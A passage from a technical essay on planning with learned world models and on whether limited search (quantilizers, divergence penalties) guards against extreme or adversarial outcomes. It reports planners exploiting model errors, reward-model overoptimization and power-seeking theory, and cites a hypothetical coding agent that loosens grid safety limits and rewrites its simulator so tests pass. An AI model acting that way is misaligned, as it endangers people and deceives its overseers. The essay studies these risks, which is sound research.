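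The score causes this failure. All five-step plans end far from a target twenty steps away, so their scores are nearly the same, and any detour a good plan needs worsens its score. Predicting all the way to the target made the score reliable again up to twenty steps, the longest distance in that test. When the robot had to reach distant goals, five-step plans succeeded in 23% of episodes without replanning and 30% with it. Success rose to 47% when the planner predicted as far as the goal, and to 76% when it received subgoals five steps ahead. These subgoals came from an expert's run of the same episode, so the planner was given the hardest part of the solution.

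Longer predictions also make the search harder, because a plan six times as long has six times as many numbers to optimize. Hierarchical planners avoid this by computing their own subgoals. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trains a second predictor that predicts further ahead in one call. Its input is a macro-action, a short code that a learned encoder computes from a sequence of ordinary actions. A first CEM search looks for macro-actions that lead to the goal. The first latent on the predicted path becomes the subgoal for a second CEM search, which plans ordinary actions with the usual predictor.

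The table shows success rates in percent. The hierarchy is built on V-JEPA 2-AC for a real Franka arm, DINO-WM for Push-T, and PLDM for mazes. PLDM, like LeWM, learns its encoder and predictor together from pixels.

| Task | Single level | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Franka, pick and place a cup | 0 | 70 |
| Franka, pick and place a box | 0 | 60 |
| Franka, open or close a drawer | 30 | 70 |
| Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 84 | 89 |
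| Push-T, goal 50 steps away | 55 | 78 |
| Push-T, goal 75 steps away | 17 | 61 |
| Maze, nearest goals | 100 | 100 |
| Maze, farthest goals | 44 | 83 |

The robot arm needs the hierarchy because picking up a cup initially moves the hand away from its position in the final scene. Both planners on the Franka used the same architecture and training data for the ordinary predictor, so the hierarchy accounts for the difference in success rates. Each pick-and-place figure comes from 50 trials, five for every combination of start and goal, and the five usually had similar outcomes, so the effective sample is smaller than 50. Even so, the gap between 0% and 60 or 70% is not due to chance. On Push-T and in the mazes, the hierarchical planner also needed only about a third as much computation as the ordinary planner.

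*H-JEPA* (2026) trains the whole hierarchy together, and its planner beats single-level planning with less computation. But it often misses plans that its own model would support. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran a three-level H-JEPA three times on the same 50 tasks in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. The runs solved 68%, 80% and 68% of the tasks, but 92% of the tasks were solved in at least one run. Starting the lowest level's search from 500 candidates instead of 100 did not improve the average, which was 70%. More levels can also hurt. On Push-T, H-JEPA solved 43% of tasks with two levels and 9% with three, probably because the episodes are too short to provide many training examples for the third level.

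### Learned values

A planner can also keep its short horizon and replace the distance to the goal with a learned estimate of how many steps remain. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) gives a reason to try this. Its reproduction of LeWM reached 94% of goals 25 steps away on Two-Room but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Of three versions of the model, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions planned best at long range, so the paper attributes the drop to the distance score rather than the predictions.

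In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) trained such an estimate, called a critic, on recorded trajectories and gave it to CEM. CEM still planned only 25 steps ahead. The table shows CEM's success rates in percent with the latent distance and with the critic.

| Task | LeWM, distance | LeWM, critic | PLDM, distance | PLDM, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room, 25 steps | 84.0 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
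| Two-Room, 100 steps | 13.3 | 73.0 | 52.0 | 49.3 |
| Cube, 100 steps | 58.0 | 77.7 | 58.7 | 69.3 |
| Reacher, strict tolerance | 80.3 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 56.3 |

The critic helps most where the direct route is blocked. On Reacher, where an arm only has to move to a new position, the distance is already a good guide, and adding the critic doubles the failure rate. The critic is another learned network and has errors of its own. As in TD-MPC2, it lets events after the last predicted step affect the choice of plan.

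### Learned skills

An 80-step plan for Push-T has 160 numbers. Couso Coddou and colleagues shorten it by planning with skills, which are codes for four consecutive actions. Their autoencoder compresses four recorded actions into a code and reconstructs them from the code and the current latent, so the same code can produce different movements in different situations. The world model learns to predict the effect of a code, and the planner searches over sequences of codes.

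A skill has half as many numbers as the actions it replaces, but the smaller search space alone does little to improve planning. An ordinary autoencoder with codes of the same size did no better than raw actions on Cube and clearly worse on the other three tasks. The successful version adds a training term that makes the codes follow a standard Gaussian, the distribution from which the planner draws its first candidates. The candidates then resemble the skills in the training data, so the model's predictions for them are more reliable.

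Couso Coddou and colleagues prove a bound that explains this. In a given state, let $q$ be the distribution of skills in the training data, $\pi_0$ the planner's first proposal, $e(l)$ the prediction error for skill $l$, and $B$ the largest error the network can make. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{l \sim \pi_0}[e(l)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{l \sim q}[e(l)] + B\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D(q \,\|\, \pi_0)}.$$

The first term on the right is the error that training already minimizes, and the second is a penalty for the mismatch. The bound covers only one prediction step and the first candidates. It is uninformative once the divergence reaches 2 nats, because the penalty is then at least $B$. It therefore gives no guarantee for a search that moves its proposal 25 nats, like the MPPI planner in the earlier example.

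Skills raised CEM's average success rate from 42% to 62% for goals 80 steps away, across three world models and four tasks. On AntMaze, the success rate rose from 0.4% to 38% for goals two maze cells away, but was only 6% for goals four cells away. The next table compares the success rates (in percent) of CEM and a single round of 9,000 plans, using LeWM with goals 80 steps away.

| Task | Raw actions, CEM | Raw actions, one round | Skills, CEM | Skills, one round |
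|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 47 | 46 | 82 | 77 |
| Push-T | 6 | 9 | 33 | 22 |
| Reacher | 70 | 67 | 69 | 76 |
| Two-Rooms | 32 | 44 | 69 | 94 |

With skills, a single round of sampling was the best of four planners on Reacher and Two-Rooms and second to CEM on the other two tasks. On Two-Rooms, 30 rounds of refinement scored 25 percentage points lower than taking the best first sample. Refinement moves the candidates away from the Gaussian that the model's accuracy depends on. This would explain the drop, but Couso Coddou and colleagues did not test it directly.

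### Straightening the latent space

Training a world model does not guarantee that the distance between latents measures progress well. Sommer and Schilling prove this with a change of coordinates. Suppose goal A lies 1 unit east of the current latent and goal B lies 2 units north. If we stretch the east-west axis tenfold, and have the predictor undo the stretch before each prediction and reapply it afterwards, every prediction is as accurate as before. But A is now 10 units away and B is still 2, so a planner that goes by distance would now rank B as closer than A.

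*Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (Wang, Bounou et al., 2026) adds a training penalty on the curvature of latent trajectories. The penalty is small when $\Delta z_t$ and $\Delta z_{t+1}$ point in the same direction, where $\Delta z_t = z_{t+1} - z_t$ is the movement of the latent in one step. This brings the straight-line distance to the goal in latent space closer to the length of the path the robot has to take, and makes gradient planning more stable.

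Fu and Ning's extra training term goes further by comparing movements with actions. For each pair of steps, it makes the angle between the latent movements match the angle between the actions. If a linear model satisfies this perfectly, the final latent is

$$\hat z_H = z_0 + B \sum_t a_t,$$

so only the sum of the actions matters. The cost then curves equally in every relevant direction, and a Push-T plan of 50 numbers has only two of these. Contact prevents real pushing from being linear, and Fu and Ning gave the term only a fiftieth of its usual weight on Push-T.

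The table shows success rates in percent on LeWM. CEM used 128 candidates in each of 30 rounds, and gradient descent used 100 updates.

| Task | Planner | LeWM | Temporal straightening | Matching actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | CEM | 89.3 | 86.7 | 92.0 |
| Push-T | Gradient | 85.3 | 82.7 | 89.3 |
| Cube | CEM | 63.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Cube | Gradient | 59.3 | 65.3 | 71.3 |
| Two-Rooms | CEM | 76.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
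| Two-Rooms | Gradient | 41.3 | 65.3 | 70.7 |
| Reacher | CEM | 83.3 | 81.3 | 80.7 |
| Reacher | Gradient | 76.7 | 81.3 | 82.0 |

The gains are large on Cube and Two-Rooms, but the differences on Push-T and Reacher are mostly within the variation between runs, which reaches 10 points. On Reacher, the same action moves the fingertip in different directions depending on how the arm is bent, so matching angles between actions imposes the wrong geometry. Fu and Ning found that the action alone predicts none of this motion, while the action and the arm's position together predict 98% of its variance.

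Straight latent paths are also not enough by themselves. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026), LeWM had the straightest paths of the models compared on Cube but a lower success rate. Aligning the latents with the robot's physical state raised success on all four tasks, even though it made the paths less straight in one comparison.

### Moving the search into training

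An amortized planner is a network that learns in advance to output good actions, so the robot needs little or no search when it acts. The inverse-dynamics policy of Nguyen and colleagues is a small example with 1.5 million weights. It takes the current latent, the goal latent and the number of steps left, and outputs the next action. Each training example uses a moment in a recording, with the frame $h$ steps later as the goal, and the policy learns to reproduce the recorded action. Training takes about 20 minutes on one graphics card and leaves LeWM unchanged. The policy does not use LeWM's predictor when it acts.

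The table compares the policy with the best of CEM, iCEM and MPPI at their default settings. Its values are percentages over 200 episodes per task.

| Task | Policy | Best sampling planner |
|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 100.0 | 87.5 |
| Push-T | 84.2 | 82.5 |
| Cube | 98.7 | 70.5 |
| Reacher | 99.7 | 70.3 |

Gradient search solved between 2.5% and 32% of the tasks. The policy's decisions took less than a hundredth of CEM's planning time. Over a whole episode, including simulation, the policy was about 35 times faster than CEM on Two-Room and Push-T and 8 or 9 times faster on Reacher.

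The policy also had an advantage unrelated to search, because it saw a new image after each of the 50 steps in an episode, while CEM saw only two images. This probably matters a lot, since the policy's individual actions matched the recorded ones poorly. On Two-Room it explained only 20% of the variance in the recorded actions but still reached every goal, because each action pointed roughly the right way and the policy corrected the error after seeing the next image. On Push-T, CEM with a tuned budget succeeded more often than the policy, 90% to 84%, and the policy's success rate fell to 70% for goals 50 steps away.

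The recordings, and whoever or whatever produced them, supply the policy's competence. Its training never asks for a lower predicted cost. RP1, the planner of Sommer and Schilling, does optimize predicted outcomes, but mostly during training. It starts with a plan of zeros, and each refinement has three steps:

1. The world model predicts where the plan leads.
2. The critic estimates how many steps would remain from there, and backpropagation gives the slope of this estimate for every action.
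3. A network takes the plan, the estimate and the slopes and outputs a correction to the plan.

Training over many pairs of starts and goals adjusts this network so that the last plan gets the best possible estimate from the critic. The network can learn to take large steps, or to ignore slopes that usually mislead. RP1 needs 9 rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for CEM. On LeWM, it solved 99% of Two-Room tasks with goals 100 steps away and 85% of Cube tasks, while CEM with the same critic solved 73% and 78%. It planned 13 times faster than CEM for one robot, and 67 times faster when 50 planners shared a graphics card.

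RP1 also learned to exploit the model. On Cube, LeWM sometimes predicted that the cube was attached to the arm after a grasp had missed it, and some of RP1's failed plans relied on these false grasps. Sommer and Schilling ran the trained planner, added the results to the model's training data, and retrained both the model and the planner. Success rose from 93% to 95% with LeWM and from 85% to 93% with PLDM, and the false grasps became much rarer but did not disappear.

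### The optimization that queries do not count

Measured by the number of queries, RP1 is a thousand times weaker than CEM. But that number leaves out RP1's training, which lowered the same kind of predicted cost over a very large number of plans and stored the result in the network's weights. Optimization power in bits accounts for the effect of training because it depends on how good the plan is, regardless of when the search took place. If RP1 and CEM return plans with equal predicted cost, they have the same number of bits. Success rates alone don't show how close RP1 comes to the lowest predicted cost.

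The effect of model errors also depends on whether the search happens during training or at decision time. Suppose one random plan in a million triggers a false grasp in the model. A search over 9,000 random plans will include such a plan in about 1% of decisions. A training run that predicts the results of tens of millions of plans may include many, and if they score well, gradient descent strengthens whatever led to them. The finished planner can then produce such a plan on its first attempt, in every situation where it scores well. Limiting the number of queries at decision time would not prevent this.

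The inverse-dynamics policy's actions may carry many bits of optimization relative to random motion but few relative to the recordings it imitates, and they don't come from a search that could exploit errors in the world model.

### World models as critics

Liu and colleagues conclude that world models are better at comparing plans than at improving them. They followed H-JEPA's gradient search on AntMaze from 720 starting states and executed its plans after 0, 10, 30 and 90 updates. The true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 updates and then stalled, at 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, so the gap between them nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

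They then took 300 states and collected eight plans for each from three sources: separate gradient searches, recordings that started in a similar state, and a generative network trained on the recordings to propose actions for a given goal. They executed every plan from the same simulator state.

| Source of the plans | Rank correlation of predicted and true error | True error of the plan the model picks | Average underestimate |
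|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recordings | 0.41 | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The model could accurately rank plans from the recordings and the proposals, but not plans that the search had optimized against it. Zhang and Li got a similar result for CEM's final candidates. The winners of the eight searches may also have resembled one another, which would make them harder to rank. Accurate ranking was not enough, however, because the plans chosen from the recordings were the worst. The recordings matched the starting state but not the goal, so they included few useful plans.

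The CriticJEPA planner draws proposals from the network at each level of the hierarchy and uses the world model to pick one. A second version first improves each proposal using a few gradient updates and a penalty for moving away from the original proposal. The table shows results over 450 AntMaze episodes and the computation per episode in trillions of operations.

| Planner | Success (%) | Computation |
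|---|---|---|
| H-JEPA's gradient search | 67.6 | 131 |
| One proposal per level | 44.7 | 0.25 |
| Best of 100 to 200 proposals per level | 78.7 | 1.62 |
| Best of 25 to 100 proposals per level, after 5 updates | 89.1 | 5.11 |

In a separate test with one model, two updates raised success from 84% to 95%, but after 20 updates it had dropped to 91%.

RP1 learns to optimize against the frozen model, whereas CriticJEPA limits how far any plan may move from the behavior in the recordings. Both do well with few updates, and RP1's success stopped improving at around eight. CriticJEPA's results, like those of the inverse-dynamics policy, indicate that a network trained on recordings can supply most of a good plan. On Cube, a single proposal per level solved every task, while H-JEPA's search solved about half. On AntMaze and Push-T, using the world model to choose among several proposals raised success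 by 34 and 17 percentage points, respectively.

### Stronger search and better proposals

A change that lets a planner reach a lower predicted cost makes its search stronger. More queries, a straighter latent space and RP1's training all do this. Better starting plans can raise success without reaching a lower predicted cost, because the plans stay where the model is accurate. Skills with a single round of sampling, the inverse-dynamics policy, CriticJEPA's proposals and warm starts from demonstrations all help in this way. Learned values and longer predictions change the score itself. Hierarchical planning combines the first two effects, since it makes the search easier but also keeps the macro-actions within their training range.

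Picking the best of $N$ proposals makes no plan more than $N$ times as likely as it was in a single draw. If the network proposes a dangerous movement once in a billion draws, picking from 100 draws selects it at most once in ten million decisions, however highly the model scores it. CEM has no such limit, because each round moves the proposal distribution towards the plans that scored well. In a hierarchy the limits at each level multiply, so with 200, 100 and 100 proposals at three levels, a particular combination of choices can become up to two million times as likely. The gradient updates in the second version of CriticJEPA also remove the strict limit, although the penalty keeps them short.

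Selecting among a policy's proposals also works with a larger model. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* used a world model to choose among eight actions proposed by π<sub>0</sub>, a robot policy that follows language instructions. This raised the success rate on 16 simulated tasks from 65% to 77%, with at most three bits of selection per decision.

Of these improvements, only hierarchical planning has results from a planner controlling a real robot. The results for faster planning, learned values, skills, straightening, the inverse-dynamics policy, RP1 and CriticJEPA all come from simulated tasks, mostly the same small set of rooms, mazes, blocks and arms, with two to eight numbers per action. The horizon study used 2,958 recorded episodes from a real WidowX arm, but no planner controlled the arm. On those recordings, the five-step score was reliable for targets at most five steps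 ahead. The released V-JEPA 2-AC, which had trained on a different robot, favoured the recorded actions for targets one step ahead and was close to chance for targets ten steps ahead.

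## Whether a weak search protects against extreme outcomes

Current planners search weakly because computing time is limited and their cost surfaces are hard to optimize. Nobody set the strength of the search with safety in mind. A designer could also limit a search on purpose, which researchers call mild optimization. The best-developed theory of it is Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers.

### The quantilizer bound

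A quantilizer takes a base distribution $\gamma$ of acceptable actions, ranks them by score, and draws one at random from the best fraction $q$. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Taylor's work, suggests weighting each action in $\gamma$ by how likely a person is to perform it, so that the quantilizer behaves like a compromise between a person and a maximizer.

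The quantilizer chooses an action $a$ from the best fraction with probability $Q(a) = \gamma(a)/q$ and never chooses one from outside it. An action on the boundary may get only part of its weight, so $Q(a) \le \gamma(a)/q$ for every action. Let $h(a) \ge 0$ be the harm an action does, which the score may ignore completely. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim Q}[h(a)] = \sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a \gamma(a)\,h(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \gamma}[h(a)].$$

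The expected harm from a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ is at most ten times that of the base distribution, and with $q = 0.01$ it is at most a hundred times. The proof assumes only that harm is never negative, so the bound also covers harms that nobody has thought of.

Suppose the base distribution $\gamma$ is uniform over 1,000 plans, and the plan with the highest score is a disaster. A maximizer always picks it. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ picks at random among the ten highest-scoring plans, so it picks the disaster 10% of the time, a hundred times as often as sampling from $\gamma$ would.

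Among rules that guarantee this bound on expected harm, the quantilizer has the highest average score. If a rule makes some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as $\gamma$ does, all the harm might come from that action, and the expected harm would then exceed the bound. The quantilizer puts as much weight on the best actions as the $1/q$ limit allows.

MIRI points out that an agent accepting any result above a threshold might build a maximizer to do its work, since this is an effective way to pass the threshold. If building one has probability $10^{-9}$ under $\gamma$, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ builds one with probability at most $10^{-7}$ per decision.

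### What the bound depends on

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is safe even if nobody has inspected the apples. It then asks where such trusted distributions come from. If one action in a thousand under $\gamma$ is a serious accident, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ may cause a serious accident in up to 10% of its decisions.

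The designer also has to choose $q$. If $\gamma$ causes an accident once in 100 million decisions and the designer tolerates one in a million, $q$ can be as low as 0.01. But a rate of one in 100 million is hard to measure, and without that measurement the designer has to guess. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open the question of when an agent could adapt this threshold itself.

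The bound applies to each decision separately. Suppose a disaster needs ten decisions in a row to go a particular way, and each has a 1% probability of doing so under $\gamma$. The base distribution produces the disaster with a probability of $10^{-20}$. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ can raise this to $10^{-10}$, and one with $q = 0.01$ can make the disaster certain. Drawing one plan for the whole task would limit the total increase to a factor of $1/q$, but a receding-horizon planner decides again after every new image. A robot that replans once a second makes 28,800 decisions in an eight-hour day.

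### The best of *N* plans

A planner that draws $N$ plans from a fixed proposal and executes the one with the lowest predicted cost has a similar bound. Suppose dangerous plans have total probability $p$ under the proposal. Selection makes no plan more than $N$ times as likely, so the planner executes a dangerous plan with probability at most $Np$. For $p = 10^{-6}$ and $N = 9{,}000$, that is 0.9%. Over 100 decisions, the bounds add up to 90%. If the decisions are independent and every dangerous plan has a lower predicted cost than all ordinary ones, the probability of executing at least one dangerous plan is 59%.

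The same planner could become a quantilizer by executing a plan picked at random from the best 90 of its 9,000 draws. On average, $Np$ of the draws are dangerous, and the planner executes each with probability at most 1/90. This cuts the bound on the risk by a factor of 90, to $100p$, or 0.01% per decision and 1% over 100 decisions. The planner keeps most of the benefit of its search. In the earlier example of 50 numbers with the target at the centre of the proposal, the typical error rises from about 0.65 to 0.75, compared with about 1 for a single random draw.

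None of this holds for CEM, because CEM moves its proposal. With the earlier cost that has a constant slope over 50 numbers, 30 rounds move each number by about five of the original standard deviations. A plan drawn from the first proposal has a probability below $10^{-175}$ of averaging more than 4 standard deviations over the 50 numbers. The best of 9,000 such draws has a probability below $10^{-171}$ of doing so, while CEM returns such a plan practically every time with the same 9,000 queries. Limits on the actions cap how far each number can go, but they do not restore the bound on unlikely combinations.

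Iterated MPPI loses the bound in the same way. If all predicted costs lie between 0 and 1 and the temperature is 0.5, one ideal reweighting makes any plan at most $e^{2} \approx 7$ times as likely. Reweighting 30 times, each time starting from the previous result, raises this limit to $e^{60}$, or about $10^{26}$. Real MPPI planners also execute an average of their candidates, as the released CEM planner does, and this average can be a plan that is very unlikely under the proposal.

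The bound holds for a fixed proposal of random motor noise, but such noise makes a poor base. If one noise plan in a thousand knocks something off the table, the bound on the probability that the best of 9,000 plans does so is 9, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. Noise also produces few competent plans, as Zhang and Li's reach-wall test showed. It makes harm that takes many coordinated steps very unlikely, but it makes useful work very unlikely for the same reason.

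### What a divergence penalty guarantees

Many systems use a softer limit, a penalty on the KL divergence from a base distribution. A quantilizer limits the largest factor by which any plan becomes more likely, whereas the KL divergence averages the logarithm of this factor. Another common measure, the chi-squared divergence, is the average of the factor itself, minus 1:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{\gamma(a)}\right] - 1.$$

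Picking the best of 9,000 fixed draws gives a largest factor of 9,000, a chi-squared divergence of about 4,500 and a KL divergence of 8.1 nats. For each figure, the table shows the highest probability that a planner could give to an event that has a probability of one in a million under the base distribution, if an engineer knew only that figure about the planner.

| Known limit | Highest possible probability |
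|---|---|
| Largest factor 9,000 | 0.9% |
| Chi-squared divergence 4,500 | 6.7% |
| KL divergence 8.1 nats | 63% |

The KL figure comes from considering only whether the event happens. If the planner gives it probability $P$, its divergence is at least $P \ln\frac{P}{p} + (1-P)\ln\frac{1-P}{1-p}$, which reaches 8.1 nats at $P = 0.63$. A seemingly strict KL budget therefore gives little protection against rare events.

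It does limit the average score if high scores are rare enough. Suppose the score has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ under the base. For any $t > 0$, a standard inequality for the KL divergence $K$ gives a limit on the average gain $\Delta$:

$$t\Delta \le K + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2\sigma^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

with the best choice of $t$. The gain grows only with the square root of the divergence.

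This protection fails when scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the base policy is arbitrarily small. Such a policy almost always behaves like the base policy but very rarely takes an action with an enormous score.

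For example, if the score follows a Student *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scores above 1,000 have a probability of about one in a billion. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises the average by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original distribution. A policy that produces scores above a million once in 100,000 decisions achieves the same gain with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. With a normal distribution of the same standard deviation, this gain would require at least 37.5 nats.

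If the enormous scores come from errors in the score, the average real result stays about the same as under the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic" because all the benefit of optimization is lost, however bad or harmless the rare overrated actions are. Under slightly stronger assumptions, they prove a similar result for drawing at random from all outcomes above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. The quantilizer's harm bound holds for any given $q$, but as the threshold rises, its average real result falls back to that of the base distribution.

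They also show that if the errors and the real value are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the real value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the average real value without limit. The independence assumption is fragile. In one of their counterexamples, the real value is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the real value lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The error is always light-tailed and averages zero, yet almost all the outcomes with the highest scores are mediocre and have a large error. Model errors in planning look more like this counterexample than like independent noise, since they concentrate on unfamiliar plans.

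Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, which are networks trained to score a language model's answers. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one sample was ambiguous. When they searched for strings with high scores, they found that giving the best string as 1% of answers would have raised the average score by only 0.026, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model. More powerful searches might find worse cases.

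For planners with a goal image, the predicted cost cannot fall below zero, so no plan can score arbitrarily well. This rules out the heavy-tailed construction but not adversarial plans, which need only a slightly lower predicted cost than a working plan. Planners that maximize a learned reward have no such bound unless the designer adds one.

### Reward models since 2022

The first careful measurements of overoptimization were made on language models. In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that optimizing against a learned reward model first raised the real score and then lowered it. At a given KL divergence, adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the learned reward but did not measurably improve the real score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train on human preferences without a separate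 reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the real score.

The next step was to ask how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model answers whose real quality is independent and normally distributed, and train on $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers. If a share $s$ of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

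$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2sM)\}}.$$

With $s = 1$ and 300,000 comparisons, the largest number tested, the data term is 13.3 nats, so a larger divergence budget $K$ can't raise the limit of $5.2\sigma$. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise it only to $6.0\sigma$. The tests used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the real judge and much smaller ones as learned scores, and a law of this shape explained 97 to 99% of the variation.

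The theory assumes that each comparison gives information only about the answers compared, whereas a world model generalizes between similar plans. If planning followed the same law anyway, a hundredfold increase in training data would justify less than 5 nats of extra optimization.

### Penalizing where the policy ends up

A penalty on each action can also miss harm that builds up over time. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows this in a simulator of diabetes care, where the score gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in every action, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

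They therefore penalize the chi-squared divergence between the states and actions that the two policies visit. Let $r$ be the correlation between the score and the real reward under the base policy. They prove that

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{real}}}{\sigma_{\text{real}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{score}}}{\sigma_{\text{score}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where each gain is relative to the base policy and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under it. With $r = 0.8$, a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a score gain of one standard deviation, the real reward must improve by at least half a standard deviation.

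The table shows the median real reward for the best penalty strength. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | No penalty | Base policy | KL on actions | Chi-squared on visited states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −57.4 | −2.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 |
| Pandemic response | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.2 | −11.2 |
| Glucose control | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 2.4 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 9.2 |

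Without a penalty, every policy did far worse than its base policy. In the traffic simulator, for example, the controlled cars blocked the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could go faster. Both penalties prevented such large declines, and the penalty on visited states did clearly better than the other in two of the environments. The comparison makes the penalties look better than they would in practice, because their strengths were chosen to give the highest real reward, which a designer would not normally know.

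The guarantee is too weak to be useful for searches as large as those the released planners run. If we treat a whole plan as one action and assume normally distributed scores, picking the best of 9,000 plans raises the score by about 3.8 standard deviations at a chi-squared divergence of 4,500. The inequality then guarantees an improvement only if the correlation $r$ exceeds 0.998. For the best of eight plans, the score rises by 1.4 standard deviations, the divergence is 3.3, and a correlation of about 0.65 is enough.

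### How much optimization the classical argument needs

The classical argument assumes that the search comes close to the true optimum. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, turn the argument into a theorem about an agent that knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected score. They compare this policy with an uninformed one, such as that of a robot with an untrained network, which will probably fall over and lie there. Under their conditions, the uninformed policy is safe, but the highest-scoring policy causes a catastrophe unless the designers have put an enormous amount of information about their preferences into the score.

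The required information is at least a small divergence term divided by the probability that a capable agent can bring about a particular outcome. If that probability is one in a million, an arbitrary objective yields a value of about 0.001 and the safety threshold is 0.5, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far larger for real systems, where describing a single outcome might take terabytes. Their main theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. An extension allows for clusters of similar outcomes, but they expect it to reduce the requirement only a little.

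A theorem about perfect maximizers does not apply to CEM on Push-T, because CEM often misses plans that its own score rates higher than the one it chooses. Many other AI systems are even further from perfect maximizers. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers often stop training early and then deploy a system with fixed weights, so it doesn't explicitly optimize an objective when people use it. They call for research on when such systems are safe. They are right to do so, because a system isn't shown to be safe just because the theorem doesn't apply to it.

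The opposite view is that strong enough optimization can produce extreme outcomes even if it falls short of the maximum. Yudkowsky took this view when he considered agents that accept any plan above a threshold. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) supports it mathematically by extending theorems on power-seeking to other decision rules, including quantilizers. The original theorems assume optimal behaviour, which is disputed. Suppose the agent is still running in nine of ten possible outcomes. If the scores are random, a maximizer ends up in one of these nine 90% of the time. A quantilizer with a uniform base distribution does the same for any $q$, so the tendency comes from the number of options, not from the strength of the search. If the base distribution instead gives the nine outcomes a total probability of 0.1%, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ chooses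 one of them at most 1% of the time.

The planning experiments support part of this view, since even a weak CEM search on Metaworld found failing plans that outscored a working one. But in those failures a simulated arm just missed its target. A search can find a plan that does large-scale harm only if that plan is among its options, and such a plan usually requires a long chain of competent steps. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and has to reduce outages. It loosens the safety limits that trigger shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. This plan is nowhere near a global optimum, and a mediocre search that could propose code changes might find it. People are safe from today's robot planners mostly because 25 steps of pushing a block include no comparably harmful plan.

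Weak search is also poor protection because a faster model can strengthen it without anyone deciding to do so. If engineers give the planner a fixed time per decision and the model becomes 48 times faster, as LeWM was compared with DINO-WM, the planner can make 432,000 draws instead of 9,000. The upper bound on its chance of drawing a one-in-a-million event then rises from 0.9% to 43%. An amortized planner can also optimize strongly with almost no queries, because the optimization is built into its weights.

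Testing a search at its current strength may miss problems that appear when it is stronger. According to *Embedded Agency*, the forms of Goodhart's law tend to appear in order as optimization increases: regressional, then extremal, then adversarial. In the adversarial form, another agent, possibly one produced by the system's own search, manipulates the measure. That agent may have no reason to start manipulating it until after the tests. The adversarial plans of robot planners are simpler because they involve errors in the learned model and no opponent.

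Engineers also have a reason to strengthen a weak search, because it often fails at the task, as Zhang and Li's small search did on Push-T. MIRI acknowledges that deliberate limits also reduce the benefits of advanced AI along with the risks, and Marklund and colleagues consider it an open problem to limit the risk without losing capability.

A stronger search does not always give better results, however. A few bits of selection were enough to improve π<sub>0</sub>, and CriticJEPA did better with few gradient updates than with many. Marklund and colleagues prove that some limited optimizer always beats the uninformed policy, however little information the score gives about people's preferences, provided that some equally good uninformed policies turn out better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The proof shows that a suitable score and degree of optimization exist but does not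 give a way to find them. Their limited optimizer has the same formula as one ideal MPPI round from a fixed starting distribution, so the result does not cover a planner that re-centres its proposal after each round.

### Making the weakness deliberate

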